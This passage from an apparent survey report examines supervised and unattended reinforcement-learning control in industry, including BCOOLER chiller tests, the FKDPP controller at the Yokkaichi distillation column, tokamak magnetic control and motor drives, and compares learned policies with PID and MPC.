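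The team found it by writing tests from engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one, so one test checked whether the networks predicted this. The team then cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, and eventually trained only on data BCOOLER had produced, although Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much.

### The alternating-day tests

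To measure the savings, BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled each site on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

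This is a better comparison than Google's historical baseline, because both controllers faced nearly the same weather and equipment. The engineers had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. However, the paper's contributors work for Google, DeepMind and Trane, all of which had an interest in a good result. The tests also ran between the hot and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near capacity and leaves the controller few options. The saving over a full year could therefore be smaller in a hot climate.

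The tests also showed that setting the limits takes people a lot of work. Building managers could tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but had never needed to write down every such situation as an inequality. Some of their limits contradicted one another, leaving no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own rules broke them. The engineers found several cases in which the limits stopped BCOOLER from making the same move as Trane's rules, and relaxed those limits. Loosening a limit authorises thousands of future moves at once, so it probably deserves at least as much scrutiny as any single recommendation in advisory mode.

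The engineers used hand-written rules throughout to choose the number of chillers and left the other settings to the networks. Chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but BCOOLER predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so it could not tell whether the remaining chillers would cope for two hours after one was switched off.

Trane's rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a sensor went too far past its limit or if BCOOLER failed to produce an action. Either company could also disable BCOOLER by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. These safeguards mattered because the team retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far, which meant the people on site were supervising a slightly different policy each day, with the same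 fallback.

BCOOLER also learned to compensate for faulty instruments. A sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water temperature limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, and the water in the main pipe came out at 45 °F. Someone who saw only the chiller setting might have rejected it as a breach. But if a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the offset disappears at once, and the policy keeps compensating for it until it has been trained on new data.

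Luo and colleagues concluded that no standard algorithm would have worked without substantial changes, and that wider use would depend on reducing the engineering needed for each new building. Some of them had begun to build simulators of cooling plants for that purpose. BCOOLER had no simulator, so it had to learn from records and from the live plant, which is rarely acceptable in a chemical plant.

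### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The longest-running industrial example is at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant, which the chemical company JSR owned until April 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now, makes butadiene, a raw material for rubber. It purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The other hydrocarbons in the mixture boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so the liquid level and the heat supply need close control. Some of the heat is waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money.

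Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A sudden rain shower could upset this balance by cooling the air around the equipment. The staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the distributed control system and with advanced process control. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, looked for a task like this and did not want to replace conventional controllers where they worked well.

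The project began in August 2020 with the control-system company Yokogawa and a Japanese government subsidy for industrial safety. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy on it. They then checked the policy's behaviour against past operating data, especially what it did when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

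For the next six months the policy only advised, and the engineers checked whether the column stayed stable, the product met its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. The team also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

The policy then took direct control for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The run was too short to establish that serious failures are rare, but it did cover winter weather, when rain and snow had made the column hard to control.

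The operators were less relaxed than the record suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently did not stop it, and the moves turned out to be sound, but the absence of takeovers reflects the staff's patience as well as the quality of the policy. Supervision relies on worried operators to take over. Operators who feel they must ask permission first have less control than the design gives them, and the pressure to leave the controller running is strong during a demonstration that both companies want to complete.

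After a maintenance shutdown, the controller returned to service and ran through the following year, in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problem caused by the model. The 2023 announcement cites the same model's continued use after plant modifications during a shutdown as a sign of robustness, but Yokogawa's later customer story describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day run. Unless these are two different shutdowns, the evidence that an unchanged policy can still work after changes to the plant is weaker than the announcement implies.

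The best-known result is a 40 per cent reduction in steam compared with what operators previously used to maintain the liquid level in this column. The figure does not apply to the whole plant. It comes from ENEOS and Yokogawa, and Control Global reported on the project in coverage of Yokogawa's user conference that Yokogawa sponsored. Unlike the BCOOLER tests, the project did not alternate days between the new controller and the existing method. Because the baseline is manual control, the figure also combines the effects of better valve settings and of more consistent adjustment than a busy operator can manage. Savings from the six advisory months would help to separate the two.

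### What surrounds the controller

The policy at Yokkaichi works within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and safety instrumentation. Sakura calls it a key principle that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The controller holds the level within 5 per cent of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2 per cent with a new model. They intend to return to the present model if the new one performs poorly.

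Operators can also stop the AI and return to normal operation of the distributed control system. At a data centre or in BCOOLER's buildings, the equivalent step hands the plant to a working set of automatic rules. At Yokkaichi, no conventional controller had managed these two valves, so an operator has to adjust them by hand every 15 minutes. This fallback was sound in 2022, when everyone on the shift had done the job the week before. It depends increasingly on training as new operators arrive who have never run the column themselves.

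But the staff also say that the controller can move both valves at once, which a person cannot, and that they have learned new techniques by watching it.

The order of the steps is probably the most transferable part of the project. A simulator exposes crude errors at no risk, and engineering review catches behaviour that scores well for bad reasons. The advisory months then test the policy on the real column while an operator can still refuse a move. Those refusals also change what happens next, so a policy that would slowly drift towards trouble if left alone might never do so at this stage. Only closed-loop operation shows how the policy performs when its decisions build on one another without interruption. The first weeks of autonomous control are therefore still a test, and need closer watching than the years that follow.

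### How FKDPP works

The algorithm at Yokkaichi is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), after its three main ideas. Yokogawa developed it in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, whose robotics researchers already had a simpler version for training robots with many moving parts. FKDPP is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a kernel method rather than a deep network.

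A kernel is a formula for how similar two situations are. A kernel method estimates the value of an action in a new situation from examples it has stored, and gives more weight to the similar ones:

Q(x) = w₁ · k(x, x₁) + w₂ · k(x, x₂) + …

Here x is the present situation together with a possible action, x₁, x₂ and so on are the stored examples, k is the similarity, and training determines the weights w. Often k follows a bell-shaped curve that falls from 1 for identical situations towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose the tank's level is 1.20 metres and the curve has a width of 0.1 metres. A stored example at 1.15 metres then has a similarity of 0.88 and one at 1.50 metres has 0.01, so the nearer example counts about 80 times as much.

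Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy can change in one update. Instead of switching at once to whichever action now looks best, the method adjusts the old probabilities:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a · exp(η · Q(a))

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A small η makes the changes gradual, so one misleading trial cannot overturn the whole policy. If opening and closing a valve each had a probability of 50 per cent, and opening now scores one unit higher, with η = 0.5 the probability of opening rises to 62 per cent.

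"Factorial" refers to splitting up the choice of action. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost 10 million combinations. If the method learns a separate part of the policy for each valve, it has only 50 moves to evaluate.

These features help the method learn from little experience. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with the Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan, gives a figure of about 30 learning trials. Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* likewise advertises fewer trials than general reinforcement learning needs, and recommends the method where PID control struggles, such as with large disturbances or a long dead time. All of these claims come from Yokogawa, which sells the method. Even with fast learning, Gopalakrishnan expects a complete deployment to take one to two years, because the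 customer has to test and validate the controller before trusting it.

The reward still determines what the policy learns. Gopalakrishnan describes penalties that grow as the process moves away from the desired outcome. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the method, considers reward design the key to the approach. At Yokkaichi, the reward had to balance a steady level and good product quality against the use of waste heat.

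The Yokkaichi column is strong evidence that a plant can move a learned controller from simulation to years of supervised autonomy, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks because its controller used a different kind of algorithm. Deep networks often need far more training and can produce confident outputs in situations unlike anything they have seen. A kernel estimate with the bell-shaped curve above fades towards zero when no stored example is similar. Its advice may still be wrong, but the failure is easier to anticipate. Google's data centres and the BCOOLER tests are closer precedents for deep networks under supervision, and both involved cooling.

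### From one column to a standard product

Since then Yokogawa has applied FKDPP to a larger and more hazardous process. In 2025 the company and the oil producer Aramco started several coordinated controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers run a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solution and uses steam to clean the solution for reuse. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the engineers again trained the controllers on a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system. The engineers introduced the controllers in three phases, one part of the unit at a time, until they ran the core process.

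The companies initially reported 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam, about 5 per cent less electricity, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. They published these figures while a detailed evaluation was under way. Supervision is also harder when several controllers act on one unit, because their combined effect may exceed the unit's limits even when each controller stays within its own.

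The software has moved closer to the ordinary control loops. In 2023 Yokogawa began to sell FKDPP as a service for a separate small controller. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a typical project at that stage. Two years of process records go into a data-driven simulator, the policy trains on it, the customer receives a performance report, and the finished model goes to a dedicated station on site. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced version R7.02 of CENTUM, the company's distributed control system. This version, on sale since 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard.

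The details come from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that the French site's software wrote and published without human review, so they should be read with some caution. According to this account, an "AI control block" runs an FKDPP model inside the field control station, the computer that also executes the plant's regulatory loops. Operators follow it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A separate function estimates quantities such as product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributed to the estimate. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, and existing customers could adopt the AI block without a separate integration project.

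Supporters of supervised control see this as a natural development, because the learned controller now has the same displays and manual switch as everything else the operator looks after. But the familiar display could mislead operators, who know roughly how a PID loop will respond to a rising level and may expect the same of a block that looks identical but moves two valves in ways nobody on the shift would have chosen. The purchase also does not include preparation, and each new site still has to build a simulator and evaluate its own model. ENEOS and Yokogawa spent 18 months on the column, from the start of the project to the end of the 35-day run.

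Honeywell, a competitor of Yokogawa, is dividing the work differently. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at a petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, run by the plastics producer Borouge International. The platform makes recommendations and some automatic decisions, and its software agents are meant to detect abnormal situations early and handle them for the operator. The announcement uses the terms "AI models" and "agents", which need not involve reinforcement learning, so the trial is not evidence for learned policies of the kind at Yokkaichi. The announcement also comes from the vendor and its customer, and it gives no measured increase in efficiency, only a "potential for significant increase".

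At Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, the software took over routine adjustments and left unusual events to people. Honeywell wants agents to handle unusual events too, so that less experienced operators can run a plant and each can look after more of it. Each operator would then supervise more equipment with less practice at taking control of it.

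## The view that fast loops should run without a person

Operators at Yokkaichi who worried about the AI's valve moves had time to phone and ask about them, but the current in a motor or the position of a fusion plasma can go wrong within a few thousandths of a second. For such fast loops, supporters of unattended control would have people set the goal, limits and stopping conditions, and leave the individual actions to the controller.

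### The case for unattended control

A controller that acts 10,000 times a second takes 288 million actions in an eight-hour shift. Nobody can approve each one, and someone watching a screen sees only the combined effect of thousands at a time. Appointing a supervisor anyway could make matters worse, because that person would seem responsible for actions they had no chance of preventing.

Human judgement therefore has to come before the run, in training and testing, and after it, when engineers can study the recordings and correct or withdraw the policy. This works best when the equipment runs in short episodes with pauses between them, as in fusion experiments. A factory motor, by contrast, may run for months.

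### Magnetic control at TCV

The clearest documented case comes from a physics experiment rather than a factory. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The researchers came from the AI company DeepMind and EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV.

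Stretching a plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but makes it unstable. In the most elongated shape the team tested, the instability had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement of 1 millimetre would reach 10 centimetres in roughly 3 milliseconds.

The control loop ran 10,000 times a second. Signal processing and logging took half of each 100-microsecond cycle, which left the network 50 microseconds. In that time it read 34 magnetic loops, 38 magnetic probes and the coil currents, and computed a voltage for each of 19 coils. The conventional design divides this work among several PID controllers and a separate calculation of the plasma's shape.

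The team trained the policy entirely in a simulator, with 5,000 copies running in parallel, usually for one to three days. They varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile from run to run, because nobody would know their exact values in the real machine, and added sensor noise and delays. A simulated run ended with a large penalty if the policy broke an operating limit or entered a region where the simulator was known to be inaccurate. A second, larger network estimated future rewards during training but was not needed on the tokamak, so only the smaller policy network had to meet the 50-microsecond deadline.

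People still made the important decisions. They chose the targets for the plasma's current, position and shape at each moment, and compiled them into the program. A conventional controller formed the plasma, then the network took over at a preset time, with its weights fixed. In a test of about 0.9 seconds, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current, well within the team's aims of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. In another test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

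Degrave and colleagues do not guarantee that their controllers will avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma that can damage the machine. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

### Later fusion experiments

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, tested the idea on a larger American tokamak. Their network converted raw sensor readings into commands for 18 coils every 250 microseconds. It usually ran near the end of a discharge (one run of the machine) so that a failure would not spoil other people's experiments.

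In one discharge the network kept control for 3 seconds, much longer than in the first trial. The operators switched off the separate conventional loop that stabilises the plasma's vertical position, with no loss of control quality. But the heating was stronger than in the training reference case, and the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Later controllers, trained differently, kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 centimetres of its target at several heating levels.

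For a future fusion power station, Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating any state outside the range covered in training as a failure that triggers the machine's protection system. People would choose the range, and an automatic check would enforce it fast enough to keep up with the plasma.

Two experiments on the Chinese device EXL-50U explored how much control a network could take over. In *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U*, the network ran for 650 milliseconds and kept the plasma's horizontal position within 5 millimetres of the target on average, compared with 16 millimetres for PID. However, the plasma current fluctuated more than under PID. The network was too slow for the coils that prevent vertical instability, so a PID loop controlled those.

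Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, also gave that vertical loop to a learned policy, but only within a fixed window of each discharge. The usual controller ran the loop the rest of the time. In one discharge the policy worked well for 100 milliseconds and visibly worse for the next 100, when the plasma current was falling and the plasma no longer behaved as it had in training. No operator could have reacted in time. The policy's control ended because someone had set the end of the window beforehand.

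Some tokamak loops are slower. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) simulates a policy for a much larger machine that adjusts the plasma's current, heating power and elongation every half second. The policy can change the heating by at most 5 megawatts per step, so crossing the full 100-megawatt range takes at least 10 seconds. An operator couldn't approve each step but could stop the sequence, so supervised control is possible.

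### Motor drives and power converters

The nearest equivalents in factories are electric drives, which power pumps, conveyors and machine tools. A drive controls its motor by opening and closing electronic switches thousands of times a second, and a bad sequence can destroy the switches by letting too much current through.

Researchers at Paderborn University in Germany trained a torque controller on a real motor despite this risk. According to their *IEEE Transactions on Power Electronics publication on safe reinforcement learning*, the policy picks the switch positions directly, and a safeguard blocks any choice that would cause an overcurrent. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization* adds that the safeguard keeps re-estimating the motor's behaviour from live measurements, so its predictions can adjust as the motor changes.

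The drive's computer only has to run the policy. A separate computer trains it and need not keep pace with the motor. *Machine Learning for the Control and Monitoring of Electric Machine Drives* (2021) reports that a policy can learn torque control this way in less than 10 minutes. Schenke's doctoral thesis at Paderborn, *Direct Torque Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor Drives* (2026), addresses the same problem.

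Inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, need similar speed. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) uses distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger trained one. The computation takes about one microsecond, or 1.1 per cent of a 100-microsecond control cycle.

These laboratory tests show that a learned controller can keep up with the equipment, but a few hours on a test bench are weak evidence of how it will behave after years of wear, dust and changing loads. Factory drives also lack the pause after each run that fusion researchers use to examine what their controller did.

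### Computing every action on time

A fast control loop must compute each action before a deadline. If a loop runs 1,000 times a second and one computation in 10,000 is late, it misses a deadline every 10 seconds on average. The late command is then based on a state the equipment has already left. The average computing time can still be excellent, so engineers care more about the worst case.

Small networks have an advantage here. A simple feed-forward network, in which data pass once from input to output, does the same multiplications and additions whatever the measurements are. The policy that controlled current and position on EXL-50U has three inputs, two layers of 32 units and six outputs, so one action takes

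3 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 6 = 1,312 multiplications

The TCV network has about 266,000 weights. A modest processor that performs 10 million multiplications a second would take about 0.13 milliseconds to run the EXL-50U network and about 27 milliseconds to run the TCV network.

*Watch Me, but Don't Touch Me!* (2017) describes the scan cycle that a PLC repeats. The built-in software copies the inputs into memory, the control program computes outputs from them, and the built-in software passes the outputs to the equipment. An engineer could store a network's weights in a table and write the multiplications into the control program. In a 10-millisecond scan on that modest processor, the EXL-50U network would fit easily, but the TCV network would not.

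A larger network can run on an edge device, a small computer next to the machine, and send its results to the PLC. The PLC then needs a rule for what to do when a result arrives late. Keeping a pump at its last speed for one more cycle is usually harmless, but leaving a motor's switches in their last position could let the current rise above its limit.

Trained policies can also run on common microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside many machines, using the software presented in *RLtools* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023). For faster loops, engineers use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits they can rearrange to match the calculation. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives computing times of milliseconds on an ordinary processor and nanoseconds to microseconds on an FPGA.

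The time a policy takes to run can vary considerably. In *Applying reinforcement learning to optical cavity locking tasks* (2025), a policy controls mirrors in a laboratory laser system so that light builds up between them. On a small edge board, the policy took 1.20 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so a 2-millisecond deadline would be less than one standard deviation above the average. The variation hardly mattered in this system because the actuator could accept a new command only every 5 milliseconds.

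The TCV team dealt with worst-case computation time before each experiment. They removed calculations needed only in training, sized the network to fit in the processor's fast cache memory, compiled it into fixed machine code, and ran an automated timing test on every policy. On EXL-50U, 99 per cent of the computations finished within 0.064 milliseconds, but the slowest took more than six times as long. It still met the 1-millisecond deadline, though a designer who had relied on the 99 per cent figure might have set a much shorter deadline.

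Robots that use cameras have less spare time in each control period. In two tasks in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), computing a prediction took an average of 28 and 38 milliseconds, excluding the first prediction of each run, while the control periods were 33 and 50 milliseconds respectively. Each prediction covers the next 16 or 24 movements, so the robot does not need a new one in every period, but it may spend at least half a second following a plan based on an old image.

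### Robots that assemble parts

Pushing an electrical connector into its socket is hard to program by hand because small position errors jam the parts. It is also hard to learn by trial and error alone, because a robot moving at random almost never succeeds and may break something. The HIL-SERL training method addresses this by having a person demonstrate the task and then correct the robot as it practises.

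*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of training with conventional robot programming. The task is to insert an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres and snap it into place. Fixed instructions handle the approach and the other predictable steps. The policy controls only the final insertion, setting two sideways speeds and one rotation 10 times a second using a wrist camera and measurements of force and motion.

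Before training, an operator recorded 20 demonstrations with a hand-held controller. During training, the operator could press a button at any moment and steer the robot, and the software learned from both these corrections and the robot's own attempts. The operator could also create awkward situations so that the policy learned to recover from them. Interventions were frequent at first and fell to zero by the end of the three hours.

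The finished policies then worked alone in 20 trials for each method.

| Method | Success, % | Average time, s |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100 | 3.5 |
| SHaRe-RL without corrections during training | 45 | 7.5 |
| SHaRe-RL without demonstrations or corrections | 35 | 7.9 |
| Imitation of the operator, with the same fixed steps | 80 | 7.4 |
| HIL-SERL | 65 | 7.4 |
| Human expert steering the robot | 100 | 4.5 |

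Without the corrections, the success rate fell by more than half. The policy also became faster than its human teacher. People tended to line up one direction at a time, while the policy learned to adjust all of them together. The HIL-SERL result comes from a rival team's comparison that limited training to three hours, so it gives little evidence of what the method can do with more time.

Twenty successes in a row are encouraging but prove little about reliability. A robot that failed 10 per cent of the time would have about a 12 per cent chance of such a streak. Stranghöner and colleagues write that industrial assembly demands failure rates near zero, and testing for that would take thousands of insertions.

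While the policy acts alone, a force limit restrains it. The limit is high when the robot moves freely and shrinks when it touches something:

F_limit = F_max · [a + (1 − a) · exp(−F/θ)]

Here F is the measured contact force, F_max is 30 newtons, and the engineers choose a and θ so that the force settles at 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. With a = 0.12 and θ = 1.7 newtons, for instance, the limit is 30 newtons in free space, 11.7 newtons when the contact force is 2 newtons, and 5 newtons when it is 5. If the force rises further, the limit drops below 5 newtons and the robot presses less hard.

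The team tested the limit by commanding the robot to push against a rigid stop with 20 newtons. On average, the force took 0.3 seconds to come within 1 newton of the 5-newton target, and a fragile part could break in that time. The limit applies only to the robot's contact forces. Protecting people nearby falls under robot safety standards.

Labour is a better argument than speed for leaving this robot unattended, since a robot that needs someone watching every insertion saves little work. The argument from speed is weak because the operator could interrupt the robot during training, and a person steering it took only a second longer per connector. Only the underlying force control, which runs 500 times a second and uses a conventional method, is too fast for a person.

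### Fast control without learning

Critics of learned control accept that people cannot approve actions in a millisecond loop, but point out that this is a reason for any automatic control, including PID controllers and interlocks, which are also fast and which engineers understand better. On DIII-D, the conventional shape controller ran at 4,000 cycles a second, the same rate as the network that replaced it, and the conventional loop for vertical position ran at 20,000.

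The EXL-50U experiments support the critics. Xing and colleagues compared PID and the learned policy in neighbouring 100-millisecond windows of seven discharges. The average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres with either controller. The policy's advantage was lower coil voltage in every discharge, which may well be useful but has nothing to do with human reaction times. In a simulation of a discharge not used for training, PID tracked a moving target more accurately than the policy. The policy did better than PID only after the researchers added the accumulated error, one of the three terms in a PID controller.

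Supporters have a good reply where the conventional alternative needs heavy computation. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem in every cycle, whereas a network does most of its computation during training. *Towards Industrial Application* (2026) tested this on a motor with a network trained by differentiable predictive control, a relative of reinforcement learning that learns through a mathematical model of the motor. Both the network and model predictive control brought the current to a new level in about 1.4 milliseconds, so replacing the optimisation did not slow the response. On tokamaks, the usual calculation of the plasma's shape takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, and the DIII-D network does not need it. In these cases speed is a reason to prefer a learned controller, though not over PID, which needs only a few operations per cycle.

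Another reply is that learning saves design work. Degrave and colleagues say that conventional tokamak controllers usually work but take substantial effort to redesign for each new plasma shape. They think existing methods could probably have held the two separate plasmas too, with a lot of engineering. With reinforcement learning, the team mostly had to change the reward and the starting conditions. This saving matters more in a laboratory that often tries new shapes than for a conveyor motor that will do the same job for ten years, unless the motor's manufacturer can reuse one training procedure across many models.

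The two kinds of control can also be combined. In some of the studies that *Reinforcement Learning for Motor Control* (2024) covers, learning only tunes a conventional motor controller. This tuning can be done slowly enough for an engineer to check the new settings, while the conventional controller makes the adjustments needed every few milliseconds.

### Restarting a process during a cyberattack

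Attackers can also create a need for speed. An intruder in a plant's network may move from one computer to the next while staff are still working out what an alarm means, which seems to justify a defence that acts by itself. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on such a defence from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The researchers built a software replica of an industrial network, attacked it repeatedly over 14 days, and used the recorded traffic to train a reinforcement learning agent.

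Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets on the network and uses them to estimate how far an attack has progressed. It can do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset all the computers in the supervisory and control parts of the network. A reset restarts the target and changes its passwords and network address, which may lock the intruder out but can also interrupt the process.

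The best version performed nearly as well as a comparison agent that could see the true state of the network, but it relied on a model of the attacker's behavior, which a real plant would not have. The researchers did not test other network layouts or kinds of attack, and left operational safety to future work.

The argument from speed is much weaker here than at TCV. The agent decides once every 30 seconds. That interval is too short for a careful investigation but long enough for an operator on duty to refuse a restart. Waiting also carries different risks. An unstable plasma is lost within milliseconds if nothing corrects it. An intruder may need minutes or days to do physical harm, while a mistaken restart does harm immediately.

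The agent also cannot tell whether a restart is safe, because packet counts don't show the water level. If the next unit stops drawing from the tank described in earlier sections while the inlet valve is half open, the water reaches the hazardous level in two minutes, and a restart would take one of them. An operator could see from the level display that it was a bad time to restart. A plant could reasonably let the agent reset an office-style supervisory computer on its own but require a person's approval before it restarts anything that controls a valve.

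## The view that conventional controllers should keep the loop

Some control engineers would keep learned policies out of the loop, even under close human supervision. PID controllers and model predictive control already work in most plants, and a learned policy would have to perform enough better to justify the cost of building, checking and maintaining it. This view still allows reinforcement learning to tune a conventional controller's settings, provided the conventional controller continues to operate the valves.

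### What plants would give up

Conventional controllers have been in use for decades. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2018) surveyed its industry committee on the impact of different control methods. For PID control, 91 per cent rated the current impact as high and nobody rated it as low or absent. Members also predicted the impact five years ahead, and 78 per cent expected PID's to remain high (IFAC, 2019). The respondents were control specialists, and they were rating PID's importance to industry, not its performance against a learned policy.

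According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID has succeeded because it performs reasonably well in most applications, has well-established tuning rules and generally needs no model of the process. But large economic gains usually require another layer that optimises the set-points, and the society considers MPC the most successful technology for this layer. By the end of 1999, MPC had at least 4,500 industrial applications, mainly in refineries and petrochemical plants.

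With a conventional loop, engineers can also calculate how wrong they may be about the plant before the loop becomes unstable. Suppose the tank from the earlier sections has its valve at the far end of a long pipe, so that a new position takes ten seconds to affect the inflow. A proportional controller, the simplest relative of PID, moves the valve by K for every metre of error. If K is too high, the controller keeps correcting errors that its earlier moves have already dealt with, and the level swings more and more widely. For this kind of tank, the boundary is

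K_max = π / (2 · k · θ)

where k is how fast the fully open valve raises the level (0.01 metres per second) and θ is the dead time (10 seconds). K_max is therefore about 15.7, or 15.7 percentage points of valve movement per centimetre of error. An engineer who chooses K = 5 has a stability margin of about 3. The valve could pass three times the expected flow, or the dead time could grow to 31 seconds, before the loop became unstable.

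Engineers have no comparable formula for a typical neural network. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey of both methods, describes stability theory as strong for MPC and minor for reinforcement learning. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, who develop learned controllers themselves, say in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) that the lack of formal guarantees discourages practitioners from adopting such controllers.

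A PID loop is also easier to troubleshoot. If the tank's level oscillates, a technician can switch the loop to manual. If the oscillation stops, the cause is probably the tuning or a sticking valve. If it continues, the cause is probably elsewhere, such as the next unit's pump. The same test works on a learned policy, but fixing the policy may require new training data, another training run and another round of checks, whereas a technician can lower the gain K of a PID loop in a minute.

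However, the margin of 3 holds only while the tank behaves as the formula assumes. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) points out that PID theory assumes a linear process, in which doubling the input doubles the response, and that many reactors are far from linear. A PID controller also cannot directly account for a limit such as a maximum reactor temperature, so engineers have to tune it to keep the temperature below the maximum.

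### How MPC chooses a move

Model predictive control takes such limits into account explicitly. Suppose the tank's level must not exceed 1.10 metres and the valve may move by at most 10 percentage points a minute. The level is 1.00 metre and the valve is 45 per cent open. The operators of the next unit have said that in one minute they will reduce their draw from 0.009 to 0.004 cubic metres per second.

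Once a minute, the controller reads the level and the valve position and predicts future levels with a model. For this tank and steps of one minute, the model is

h(k+1) = h(k) + 0.6 · u(k) − 30 · q(k)

where h is the level, u the valve position from 0 to 1, and q the draw. The controller then searches for the three valve positions that make the sum of

(h(k) − 1.0)²

over the next three minutes as small as possible, while keeping h at or below 1.10 and each change in u at or below 0.10.

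Waiting for the draw to fall and then closing the valve as fast as permitted would give levels of 1.00, 1.09 and 1.12 metres, the last of which exceeds the limit. The best plan starts closing the valve immediately, moving it to about 39, 29 and 19 per cent, and gives levels of 0.96, 1.02 and 1.01 metres.

The controller carries out only the first move, to 39 per cent. A minute later it measures the level again and makes a new plan, so it can reopen the valve if the next unit keeps drawing after all. An ordinary PID controller would do nothing until the level began to rise, unless an engineer had added a separate correction for the draw.

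In this example MPC moves the valve itself, but *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that a PID loop still moves it in most industrial applications.

### MPC and learned policies compared

The table follows the comparison by Reiter and colleagues, who warn that it simplifies and that exceptions exist.

| | MPC | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An optimiser must be able to use it while the plant runs | Training usually needs a simulator, but operation needs no model |
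| Computing time | Little in advance, much at every step | Much in advance, little at every step |
| Constraints | Part of the calculation at every step | Hard to guarantee |
| Adaptation | Engineers can change the model, limits or costs directly | Usually needs retraining |

Reiter and colleagues note that many successful reinforcement learning policies were trained on a model, although advocates often say the method does without one. Reinforcement learning differs from real-time optimisation in the kind of model it can use. A training simulator may contain on/off switches, logical rules and other features that an optimiser could not handle fast enough. That helps in plants where engineers can simulate the process but cannot optimise it in real time.

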